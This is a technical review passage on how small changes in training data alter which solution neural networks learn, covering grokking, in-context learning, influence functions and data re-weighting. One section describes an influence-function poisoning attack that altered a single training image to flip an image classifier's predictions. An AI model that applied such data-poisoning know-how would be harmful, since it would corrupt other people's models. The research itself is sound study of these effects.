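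If κ is at least 2, using only the more efficient circuit reaches a given total strength with the smallest weights overall. If κ is below 2, the smallest weights come from using both circuits, with strengths proportional to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights 2% larger than the generalising one. By direct calculation, the generalising circuit then gets about 51% of the total strength for κ = 1.2, 68% for κ = 1.9 and 100% for κ = 2. Depending on κ, the same 2% difference can therefore have almost no effect or completely determine which circuit is used, as in the diagonal networks of different depths.

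For κ above 2, each circuit on its own is also a local minimum. A network could therefore keep the circuit it learned first, even after the other had become more efficient. The outcome would then depend on the training history as well as the final training set.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Two experiments test what happens near the critical size. In the first, Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the sums until it generalised perfectly, then continued training it on a subset of them. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. The network saw no new examples in the second phase, so ungrokking differs from the usual kind of forgetting, in which new material displaces old.

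Test accuracy changed sharply at a particular subset size, and that size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because weight decay penalizes both circuits in the same way. Ungrokking also appeared in many of nine further tasks, and in most of them the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

The change looks less abrupt in the networks' internal scores. As the dataset grew, the ratio of the generalising circuit's logit to the memorising circuit's logit rose steadily, over six orders of magnitude. Test accuracy records only which answer gets the highest total score, so it can jump while the ratio changes smoothly. In a sweep of seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, each about 25% larger than the last, some networks settled at intermediate accuracy when the subset was of intermediate size. This points to a mixture of circuits whose proportions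 shift gradually with the data. (The logit measure is imperfect and tends to overstate the generalising circuit.)

In the second experiment, Varma and colleagues trained networks from random weights. They chose 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and trained ten networks with different random seeds at each. Neighbouring sizes differed by only about 29 examples, or 2%. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in what Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking, where test accuracy rises long after the network has fit the training set, but only to an intermediate value (83% in one run).

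Semi-grokking shows that a single network can combine the two circuits, though such runs were rare. Other networks combined them temporarily before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, stayed at a test accuracy of about 55% for ten million passes through the data before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that longer training would have led many of the partly generalising networks to generalise fully.

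The network's starting weights also mattered. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. So for a range of dataset sizes, a network's earlier training affects what it learns from the same data.

In each comparison that Varma and colleagues made, the network that started from the generalising solution ended with a lower training loss than the one that started from random weights. The network that started from random weights had therefore not found the best available solution, perhaps because the time needed to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. This is a simpler possible explanation than two stable solutions at one dataset size. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, since the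 starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### Later work on the critical size

A more basic limitation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias with an effect similar to weight decay's, but their experiments do not establish this.

Several later papers give more weight to speed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures separately how long networks take to memorise and to generalise, and tests whether these times predict the model size at which grokking begins. Memorisation time depends on the ratio of the dataset's complexity to the model's capacity, so larger models memorise faster. Smaller models can generalise before they have time to memorise, in which case generalisation is not delayed. These findings add to the efficiency account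 more than they contradict it, because Varma and colleagues' account also requires the generalising circuit to develop slowly. But they mean that efficiency alone cannot predict what a network has learned after limited training.

More data also doesn't always speed up generalisation. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) compares dataset sizes that are all large enough for a network to generalise, and points to a "sweet spot" among them. It also cites experiments in which networks learned a parity task from small datasets but failed to learn it from a larger one within the same training budget. Exceeding the critical size therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise within a fixed training budget.

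Recent papers still use the critical dataset size. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) starts from it to study grokking with too little data. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which trains networks with 12,000 weights from many random seeds, measures a threshold in coverage, the share of all possible inputs that appear in training. It attributes this threshold to the critical dataset size.

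### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

Through in-context learning, a language model can often perform a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. As with the question about memorising sums, the model may have learned a general method, or it may recognise tasks from its training and reproduce their answers.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of task diversity using linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer sees a sequence of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y is w·x plus noise, and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. All training sequences use tasks from a fixed pool of M, but the inputs and the noise are always new.

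There are two natural solutions. A network can compare the pairs with every task in the pool and average those tasks, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible method for tasks from the pool, but it works poorly on new ones. Alternatively, the network can estimate w from the pairs alone by ridge regression,

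w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y collect the earlier inputs and answers and I is the identity matrix. This makes no use of the pool and is the best method for entirely new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the first method. For a fixed amount of training, its predictions moved smoothly towards those of ridge regression as the pool grew, and were close to them by about 16,000 tasks.

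Raventós and colleagues also increased the number of sequences per task. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the additional data made the network recall the pool of training tasks better. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the data came from the same pool. The changeover therefore became steeper with more data. They observed the threshold in their experiments, and extrapolated from the steepening that the changeover would become a sudden switch in the limit of unlimited data.

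The observed range also spans a doubling of the number of tasks, which is more than a small change in the data. An experiment that increases the number of tasks by 1% near the threshold could show how much small differences affect the outcome.

A smaller network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold. Adding or widening layers raised it in the smaller network, presumably by giving the network more capacity to store tasks. The threshold also rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the number of dimensions rose from 8 to 32.

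Above the threshold, the networks had a higher training loss than they would have had by recalling the pool. Implicit bias in the narrow sense, a preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well, therefore doesn't explain the result. The regression networks of Boursier and Flammarion also ended at a solution with a higher training loss than others they could represent.

Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of two networks, one trained on a limited pool of tasks and one on unlimited tasks. When the pool had fewer than 2¹³ tasks, the averaged network performed much worse than either original, but with larger pools it performed only slightly worse. Networks on the two sides of the changeover therefore seem to lie in different regions of weight space.

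### Four methods in one network

Similar behaviour appears in networks trained on sequences. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the present one. They varied the number of chains from 4 to 2,048 and tested the networks on familiar and new chains.

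The error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains increased, then dropped abruptly at about 64. Above that number, the error was almost the same on familiar and new chains. The number of chains doubled at each step, as in the regression experiments.

Park and colleagues identify four methods behind these results. A network can use the frequency of each state or of each transition between states. With either, it can retrieve similar chains from training or infer the new chain directly. A weighted average of the four methods fitted each network's predictions almost perfectly. Near the boundaries, more than one method had substantial weight. An abrupt change in error on new chains can therefore come from a shift in the mix of methods within a single network.

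At intermediate diversity, the mixture also changed during training. Networks first retrieved, then learned to infer, and then slowly returned to retrieval because it gives a slightly lower training loss. With 128 training chains, error on new chains dropped after about 600 steps and later rose again, while performance on familiar chains showed no such reversal. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains for the best inference method to appear at all, probably because it memorised chains faster.

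### Does the threshold move with longer training?

Raventós and colleagues argue that, for regression, the threshold does not depend only on which solution a network learns first. If it did, longer training should move it, but in the smaller network the threshold stayed in place when they increased the training data eightfold. Above the threshold, the network's distance to ridge regression kept falling for two million steps, while below it the distance fell at first and then rose as the network shifted to recalling the pool.

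*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes what this implies. In its regression experiments, networks above the threshold moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising solution. With 256 or 512 tasks, they approached the memorising solution faster. The paper therefore predicts that networks will end up memorising at every level of diversity if they are trained for long enough. The disagreement is about what would happen if training had continued. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a network can approach both solutions at once, especially when a large pool of tasks makes their predictions similar.

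*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds in the number of tasks that could reconcile these views. The first depends on speed, because memorisation slows as the number of tasks grows, while the generalising circuit takes about the same time to form. The second probably depends on capacity, since a network of limited size can store only so many tasks. Longer training should help a network memorise between the two thresholds, but not beyond the second. This would explain why some networks return to memorisation and others don't, although the capacity explanation is still tentative.

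Other studies suggest that the location of the threshold depends partly on how it is defined. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), the gap between performance on old and new tasks narrowed gradually as the number of tasks increased from 24 to 192. The same happened in a kernel model, whose features stay fixed. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a clearer difference during training, with error on new tasks rising when there are few training tasks and falling when there are many. But its boundary between memorisation and generalisation is rough and based on a chosen size of the gap.

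Diversity depends on how widely the training tasks spread in direction as well as on how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies this spread. Networks began to solve tasks well outside the training range when the spread reached about 120 degrees. With a narrower spread, a network could fail on tasks in new directions even if it had trained on many tasks. Unlike the threshold in the number of tasks, this angle hardly changed with the number of dimensions, and it did not change with the network's depth.

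### Comparing the three kinds of change

The experiments differ in how fine their steps were, what individual networks did near the boundary, and whether earlier training mattered.

| What changes | Finest steps near the boundary | Individual networks near the boundary | Effect of earlier or longer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sentence types | One percentage point of the copied statements | Stable runs follow one rule, others swing between rules | Networks learn the linear rule first, and some later change to the hierarchical one |
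| Number of training sums | About 2% | Most memorise or generalise, a few combine both | Networks that have already generalised need fewer examples to keep doing so |
| Number of tasks or chains | A doubling | Predictions are a mixture of methods | Some networks return to recall after learning the general method |

The grammar experiments give the strongest evidence for all-or-nothing outcomes in single runs. A change of 500 statements altered how often networks reached each rule, and networks that settled on a rule followed it almost completely. In arithmetic, most of the variation near the critical size came from the seed, so adding 29 examples does not reliably turn a memorising network into a generalising one. The in-context experiments show the sharpest boundaries in average performance on new chains, but also the clearest evidence that a network can blend several methods.

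Only the arithmetic experiments properly test whether the direction of a change in the training data matters, because they change the training set partway through and compare the result with training from scratch. The Markov-chain networks return to recall while the set of chains stays the same, which is a different effect. The corresponding grammar experiment would start with networks that follow the hierarchical rule, add right-branching statements to their training data in small steps, and record the share of these statements at which each network stops following the rule. If that share were higher than the share at which networks trained from scratch stop learning the rule, the grammar switch would also depend on training history.

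## Measuring the response to a small change in the data, and using it to choose a solution

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the training data and then looked at what the networks had learned. Another approach starts with a trained network and estimates how its behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. If these estimates are accurate, researchers can use them to choose data that steer training towards a particular solution.

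### Leaving out one example

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. One trains a network on all n examples, trains another without example z, and compares their losses on a test example. Doing this for every example takes n extra training runs, which is rarely practical.

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. The formula follows in four steps:

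1. At the trained weights θ the average loss is at a minimum, so the gradients of all the examples cancel out.
2. Removing z takes away its contribution and leaves a gradient of −(1/n)∇L(z, θ).
3. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient changes by HΔ.
4. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again, so Δ = (1/n)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

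The loss on a test example then changes by approximately

(1/n)·∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. It locates the new minimum from the curvature at the old weights, so the new minimum must be close to them. The formula contains no information about other valleys of the loss. Koh and Liang note that influence functions depend on the model "not changing too much".

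The earlier comparison of L1 and L2 penalties, in which one of 1,000 training inputs changed, shows what happens when this assumption fails. With the L2 penalty, the formula predicts that one weight falls by 0.0052 and the other rises by the same amount, and refitting confirms this. With the L1 penalty, the unused weight sits at a kink in the loss, so the formula can be applied only by holding that weight at zero. It then predicts that the other weight falls from 0.95 to 0.94995, but refitting moves all the weight from one feature to the other.

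Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which had not fully converged. Judging by its Hessian, the loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a damping term to make the formula usable. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained this network for 30,000 steps from its existing weights instead of from random ones. This keeps the new network near the old one, so the test could easily miss a switch to a different solution that would occur in training from scratch.

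### Sixteen flipped predictions from one image

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to find small alterations to training images that would do the most damage. They trained a network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They then targeted 30 test photographs of one dog and altered a single training image in a way people could not see. After retraining, the network changed its prediction on 16 of the 30.

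Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of the network, an image classifier called Inception v3, and froze all the earlier layers. This is equivalent to logistic regression on a fixed set of features. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so training had no separate valleys to switch between, although the result looks like a switch caused by a tiny change in the data. The altered image moved the decision boundary far enough to put 16 similar photographs on the other side of it, much as a slight shift in a linear predictor can flip a label when the output is close to zero.

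The alteration was also much larger in the features that the last layer receives than in the pixels. In pixels, attacked training images changed by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features, the change was about as large as that average distance. The attacked image was also unusual because it contained both a dog and a fish. The network's confidence in its label was 77%, the lowest in the training set, and examples with a high loss have more influence.

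When each attack targeted a single test image, altering one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. These results show that a single example can strongly influence predictions in a training set of 1,800. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to become harder with more training examples.

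Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, cite the 16 flipped predictions as evidence that the two training runs followed different weight dynamics. The runs certainly produced different functions. But because the earlier layers were frozen, we can't conclude from this case whether a small change in the data would lead a whole network to learn different features or a different rule. Testing that would require retraining all the layers with and without the change, over many seeds.

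### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Later studies found that influence estimates are much less reliable when all the layers are trained. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the small convolutional network was one of the few deep networks on which the method had been shown to work. It tests a variety of others and concludes that the estimates are quite fragile. Even leave-one-out retraining, the standard for judging the estimates, could be noisy on ImageNet, a very large image collection.

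Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five problematic assumptions behind influence functions, about convexity, numerical stability, the course of training and the divergence of the weights. They found ways to address most of these, but not the divergence. As training continues, the weights of the runs with and without the data change drift apart and the estimates lose their predictive power, even if training involves no randomness. This fits the stability analysis of Hardt and colleagues, where training steps shared by both runs can push them further apart when the loss is not convex.

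Random variation in training can also change which examples seem influential. *f-INE* (2025) calculated influence scores by three common methods in repeated training runs on the same dataset, shuffled differently each time. Each method identified inconsistent sets of influential examples from run to run.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. They found training examples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. Measuring the whole distribution is appropriate when outcomes are bimodal. They also derived influence functions as a limiting case of their method without assuming convexity, so the influence function formula can be meaningful for deep networks even when its original derivation doesn't apply.

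The opposite response is to remove the randomness. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, then uses an exact derivative of the whole training process to predict the effect of changing the data. It checks the predictions by dropping random blocks of data, retraining in the same order and correlating the predicted results with the actual ones. The predictions hold only if the training recipe makes the outcome vary smoothly with the data, so they fail at a switch, where the outcome changes abruptly.

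### Susceptibility as a covariance

The influence formula also requires the inverse of the Hessian, which does not always exist. In the two-feature regression problem, for example, the loss has no curvature along the line of solutions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Large networks have many such flat directions, including the rescaling of a ReLU neuron's weights.

Susceptibilities avoid the inverse by measuring what happens at many weight settings near the trained ones. The researcher first chooses an observable φ(w), a number that can be calculated from the weights w, such as the loss on a test set. The Bayesian posterior, restricted to the neighbourhood of the trained weights, assigns a probability to each nearby setting:

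p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

Here L is the average loss, w\* the trained weights and γ the strength of the pull towards them. The factor nβ sets how strongly the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss. Researchers sample from the posterior by running gradient descent with added noise, starting at w\*.

Now shift a small share h of the training distribution towards one example x. This multiplies the probability of each weight setting by a factor proportional to exp(−nβ·h·(ℓₓ − L)), where ℓₓ is the loss on x. Settings that do relatively well on x become more probable. The average of φ rises if those settings also have a high φ, and falls if they have a low one. The susceptibility is the rate of this change divided by nβ, and it equals a covariance:

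χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L).

For example, suppose that half of the nearby settings have φ = 1 and a loss on x 0.2 above the average for these settings, while the other half have φ = 3 and a loss on x 0.2 below it. The covariance is −0.2, so χₓ is 0.2. With nβ = 100 and h = 0.001, the formula gives a rise in the average φ from 2 to 2.02, which is correct to three decimal places. With h = 0.1, it gives a rise to 4, which is impossible because no setting has a φ above 3. The true value is about 2.96.

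If φ is the loss on another example, this covariance is called a Bayesian influence function. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that it approaches the classical influence function when there is plenty of data and the classical assumptions hold. Unlike the classical formula, it remains well defined when the loss has flat directions, and at any point during training.

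### From measurements to data weights

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse. They arrange them in a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the examples, the resulting changes in the observables are

dμ = χ·dh, up to a constant.

To find data that produce a desired change dμ, they solve this equation for dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many re-weightings would work. The pseudo-inverse of χ selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. They call the method "patterning".

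Choosing between two solutions that fit the data equally well requires a suitable observable. Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, because the Bayesian odds favour the solution with the lower coefficient when the losses are equal. They estimate the coefficient as nβ times the average extra loss at weight settings near the solution. Because this estimate is an average over the posterior, it has a susceptibility for every training example.

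To favour solution A over solution B, we aim to lower the coefficient of A and raise that of B. In the simplest case, where the two rows of χ are uncorrelated and have the same norm, the best weight change for each example is proportional to χ_B − χ_A. An example gets more weight if it raises the complexity of B more than that of A.

### Two rules for parentheses

Wang and Murfet tested the method on a task that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025. A small transformer receives a sequence of up to 40 opening and closing parentheses and decides whether it is correctly nested. Every training sequence that is not correctly nested has unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so two rules fit the training data perfectly:

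- Nested accepts a sequence only if every parenthesis has a proper partner, as in (()()).
- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses, including ))((.

The out-of-distribution test consists of sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The right answer is to reject them, so a network that follows Nested scores close to 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores close to 0.

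To find influential training sequences, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 of them in 30 networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution scores to the three with the lowest. The sequences whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups were of two recognisable kinds.

An "almost nested" sequence is correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in (()))). Increasing the weight of these sequences should raise the complexity of Nested, possibly because a network following Nested has to detect an error in the last two symbols of an otherwise valid sequence, so its weights can vary less.

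An "almost equal" sequence has two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and its closing parentheses tend to come early, as in ))(). More precisely, if each opening parenthesis is a step up and each closing one a step down, the path spends at least as many steps below its starting height as above it. These sequences should raise the complexity of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so the added examples don't show which rule is right. Adding images that contradict a shortcut is different, because training on them directly penalizes the network for using the shortcut.

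Wang and Murfet generated many sequences of each kind and built two modified training sets. They trained 100 networks on the original set and 100 on each modified set, using ten seeds and ten orders of the data.

| Training set | Sequences removed | Sequences added | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (200,000 sequences) | None | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" sequences | 36,600 | 36,600 (18,300 different ones, twice each) | 0.004 |
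| With "almost equal" sequences | 67,100 | 76,000 (19,000 different ones, four times each) | 0.497 |

On the original data the outcomes were bimodal, with most networks following Equal-Count and some following Nested. When "almost nested" sequences were added, all 100 networks followed Equal-Count. When "almost equal" sequences were added instead, more networks followed Nested than with the original data, although many still did not.

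### An effect with an unexpected cause

The theory predicts what should happen to each solution's local learning coefficient, as well as which rule the networks will learn. Wang and Murfet checked the prediction about the coefficient by measuring it for 15 of the original networks on all three datasets.

The "almost nested" data behaved as intended. The coefficient rose substantially for networks that followed Nested and hardly changed for those that followed Equal-Count.

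The "almost equal" data were expected to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the coefficients of all the networks fell, and those of the Nested networks fell most. The data made Nested simpler instead of making Equal-Count more complex. The difference between the two coefficients still moved in favour of Nested, which agrees with the shift in the rules that networks learned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

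The method predicted the direction of both shifts in behaviour, but the explanation behind the second prediction was partly wrong. If someone used susceptibilities to design a dataset for another task, an unintended mechanism could shift behaviour in the opposite direction to the one they wanted.

### How large the change was

Neither modification of the dataset was small in the sense needed for a switch. The first replaced about 18% of the training sequences. The second removed about 34% and added sequences that made up about 36% of the new, slightly larger set.

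The change is even larger relative to how common these sequences normally are. In 100,000 randomly generated sequences, Wang and Murfet found about 500 of the "almost nested" kind and 3,700 of the "almost equal" kind. In the modified sets, the added sequences made up about 37% and 70% of all the incorrect sequences, respectively. Wang and Murfet think adding "almost nested" sequences had the stronger effect because they are rarer.

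Repeating the same sequences also made the training set less diverse, which can itself change what a network learns, as Qin and colleagues found in their grammar experiments. A general loss of diversity can't explain why the two datasets pushed networks in opposite directions, but it could have contributed to the size of either effect.

Each kind of sequence was tested in only one amount, so the results don't show how much would have been enough. Replacing 500 sequences at a time and recording the share of networks that follow each rule would help answer this. If one rule's share dropped from about a third to zero within one or two steps, the parenthesis task would provide a switch that the experimenters had chosen in advance.

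### Re-weighting in language models

Wang and Murfet also tried to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit, a known mechanism that continues repeated text, in a language model with 3 million parameters. If *the cat* has appeared earlier and the model reads *the* again, the circuit raises the probability of *cat*. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens (words or pieces of words) most closely connected with this circuit. They then multiplied the loss on the tokens with the strongest connection by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting.

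A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made it form earlier and more strongly. Models trained with normal weights usually developed one induction head (the component that copies the repeated text) and sometimes two, but models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

These are again large changes to the data, and the response was graded. It's also not very surprising that a model fails to learn to continue repeated text when the training loss ignores it. The experiment is more useful as a check that susceptibilities had identified the right tokens. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

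Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a much larger reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Such models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, regardless of content. The researchers re-weighted the training pairs to raise accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style ("Hard"), accepting lower accuracy on pairs where the right answer does ("Easy").

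Over five seeds, accuracy on the Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The re-weighted model relied less on style, as intended, but it still did better on Easy pairs than on Hard ones, so it still relied partly on style instead of content. The weights calculated for this model also worked in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, which suggests they reflect properties of the data as well as of one network.

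As a side effect of the intervention, accuracy collapsed on safety questions that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the problem to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing the adjustment for those pairs.

### Linear response near a switch

All these methods estimate a rate of change at the current dataset and use it to predict the effect of a larger change. Near a switch, that rate can change very quickly.

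Lee and colleagues show why with a posterior that is split between two solutions, U and V, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution. The other comes from the difference between the solutions:

p(1 − p)·(Lᵢ,U − Lᵢ,V)·(Lⱼ,U − Lⱼ,V),

where Lᵢ,U is the average loss on example i under solution U, and so on. Suppose the solutions differ by 5 nats on both examples. The second part is then 6.25 when the solutions are equally probable, 0.25 when one has a probability of 99% and 0.0025 when it has 99.99%. The response to a change in the data is therefore largest in the middle of a switch and gives little warning before it.

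In the earlier Bayesian example, about 23 added examples cancelled the simpler solution's advantage. At the start, the probability of the more complex solution rises at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ per example. Extending that rate in a straight line to 24 examples predicts a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, but the actual probability is above 99%.

The logarithm of the odds, by contrast, changes by a steady 5 nats per example, so one can correctly predict where the switch comes from that rate and the starting odds. Wang and Murfet's observable has a similar advantage, because they measure the complexity of each solution separately and complexity enters the log odds directly. But they first need a trained network for each solution, so they can't use the method to anticipate a solution that nobody has found yet. A sampler that stays close to one trained network would also miss the part of the covariance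 that comes from the difference between solutions.

Lee and colleagues tested some of these ideas on changes during training. They trained a two-layer linear network to associate animals and plants with their properties. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. At each point in training, the researchers estimated how the example *dog* influenced the loss on other examples.

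Early on, *dog* helped the network learn about *sparrow*, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, *dog* increased the loss on *sparrow*. The influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. Retraining without *dog* gave a similar pattern. In a further test, removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when the estimated influence peaked.

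This is good evidence that influence can grow and change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. But it comes from different times in training on one dataset, not from different datasets at the end of training. The corresponding test for a data switch would measure susceptibilities at many mixtures on both sides of the switch and compare them with the results of retraining.

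### Whether training follows the posterior

Susceptibilities describe the posterior, but networks are trained by gradient descent. The parenthesis experiment supports a connection between the two, because data chosen using a calculation on the posterior shifted the results of ordinary training in the expected direction.

The results on the original data are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian odds. If two solutions fit the 200,000 training examples equally well, a difference of 1 between their local learning coefficients gives the simpler one odds of 200,000 to 1. Yet a substantial minority of the networks learned Nested. If that share were 31%, in line with the mean accuracy, the odds would be about 2.2 to 1. Since log n is about 12.2, the coefficients would then differ by less than 0.07. They could be that close, and the odds formula leaves out smaller terms that would then matter. It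 seems more likely that the starting weights and the order of the data decide which rule many runs reach, as they do in the two-feature example with three layers.

The posterior could still be a useful guide in that case. Making one solution more complex might reduce the number of starting points from which training reaches it, even if the share of runs that reach it does not match the posterior probability. A stricter test would be to measure the difference in complexity for a series of datasets and check whether it predicts the share of networks that learn each rule.

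### A critical point in the data

Some physical systems change abruptly when a parameter passes a critical value. If a network learns from data produced by such a system, its response might also change abruptly at that value. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied a system where this could happen in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, but they did not design the experiment to look for it.

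The researchers used percolation, a model of connection through a random medium. Each site on a square grid is occupied with probability h, and a state percolates if neighbouring occupied sites form a path from bottom to top. On an infinite grid, such a path appears abruptly at h ≈ 0.593. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict percolating states site by site on a 16 × 16 grid, with h between 0.35 and 0.6.

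They saw no special behaviour near the critical point and attributed this to the small grid, since a truly abrupt change occurs only as the grid becomes infinitely large. The design also makes such behaviour harder to detect. The training range barely extends past the critical value, and every training state percolates, which removes the most obvious difference between states on either side of it. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether abrupt changes in a physical system cause abrupt changes in what a network learns.

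Away from the critical point, the measurements helped predict how changing the data would affect learning. Hitchcock and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the sites that had to be occupied for a path to exist, which indicated that smaller values of h would make percolation easier to learn. The network learned to generate connected paths faster when they retrained it with more data from the lower part of the range, and more slowly with more data from the upper part. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly.

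## Evidence from language models in pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of the clear switches so far came from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Language models in practical use are far larger and learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a much smaller set of selected examples. Researchers have looked for abrupt effects of changes in the training data at both stages.

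### A threshold for learning facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, with wording that varies between appearances. They counted a fact as learned only if the model completed a sentence about it with exactly the right words. They varied r, the share of training tokens that came from the biographies, and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights.

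For models with 70 million weights they used 320,000 biographies, 32 billion training tokens and three seeds at each value of r.

| Share of biographies (r) | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

Random guessing gives about 0.4%, so the models learned almost nothing from the biographies until the biographies made up more than a quarter of the data. The standard deviations are small, so these accuracies are not averages over successful and failed runs. But above the threshold, accuracy climbs over a wide range of r, and individual models learned some of the facts and not others. Each step of 0.05 in r also replaces 1.6 billion tokens, which is not a small change.

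A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero up to r = 0.3 and reached 80% at r = 0.4. No value between these was tested, so the change could be anything from a sudden jump to a steep climb.

Another comparison by Gu and colleagues comes closest to showing a switch. They kept the biographies at 20% of the tokens and varied the number of different biographies. The 410-million-weight model scored 39.8% with 720,000 biographies and 1.2% with 800,000, although each biography appeared only 10% less often in the second case. The scores seem to cover all 1.28 million people, including those left out of training, so 39.8% would mean that the model had learned about 70% of the facts in its training data. Such a large drop would count as a switch if it held up over many seeds. The published figures give no spread over seeds for this comparison, and Gu and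 colleagues say that the cost of training kept them from repeating every experiment.

Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. At r = 0.2, a 70-million-weight model still had near-zero accuracy after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r, so in practice a model that will never learn the facts is hard to distinguish from one that would take impossibly long to learn them.

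### Why a model ignores the biographies

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits in total. Each further bit that it spends on web text lowers the loss by less than the one before, while each bit spent on facts lowers it by the same amount until the model has stored them all. Facts are worth learning only if

r·p > (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1).

The left side is the gain from one bit spent on facts, where p is the frequency of each fact in the biographies. The right side is the gain from the last bit spent on web text, if the whole model is devoted to it. A and α describe how the loss on web text falls as capacity grows.

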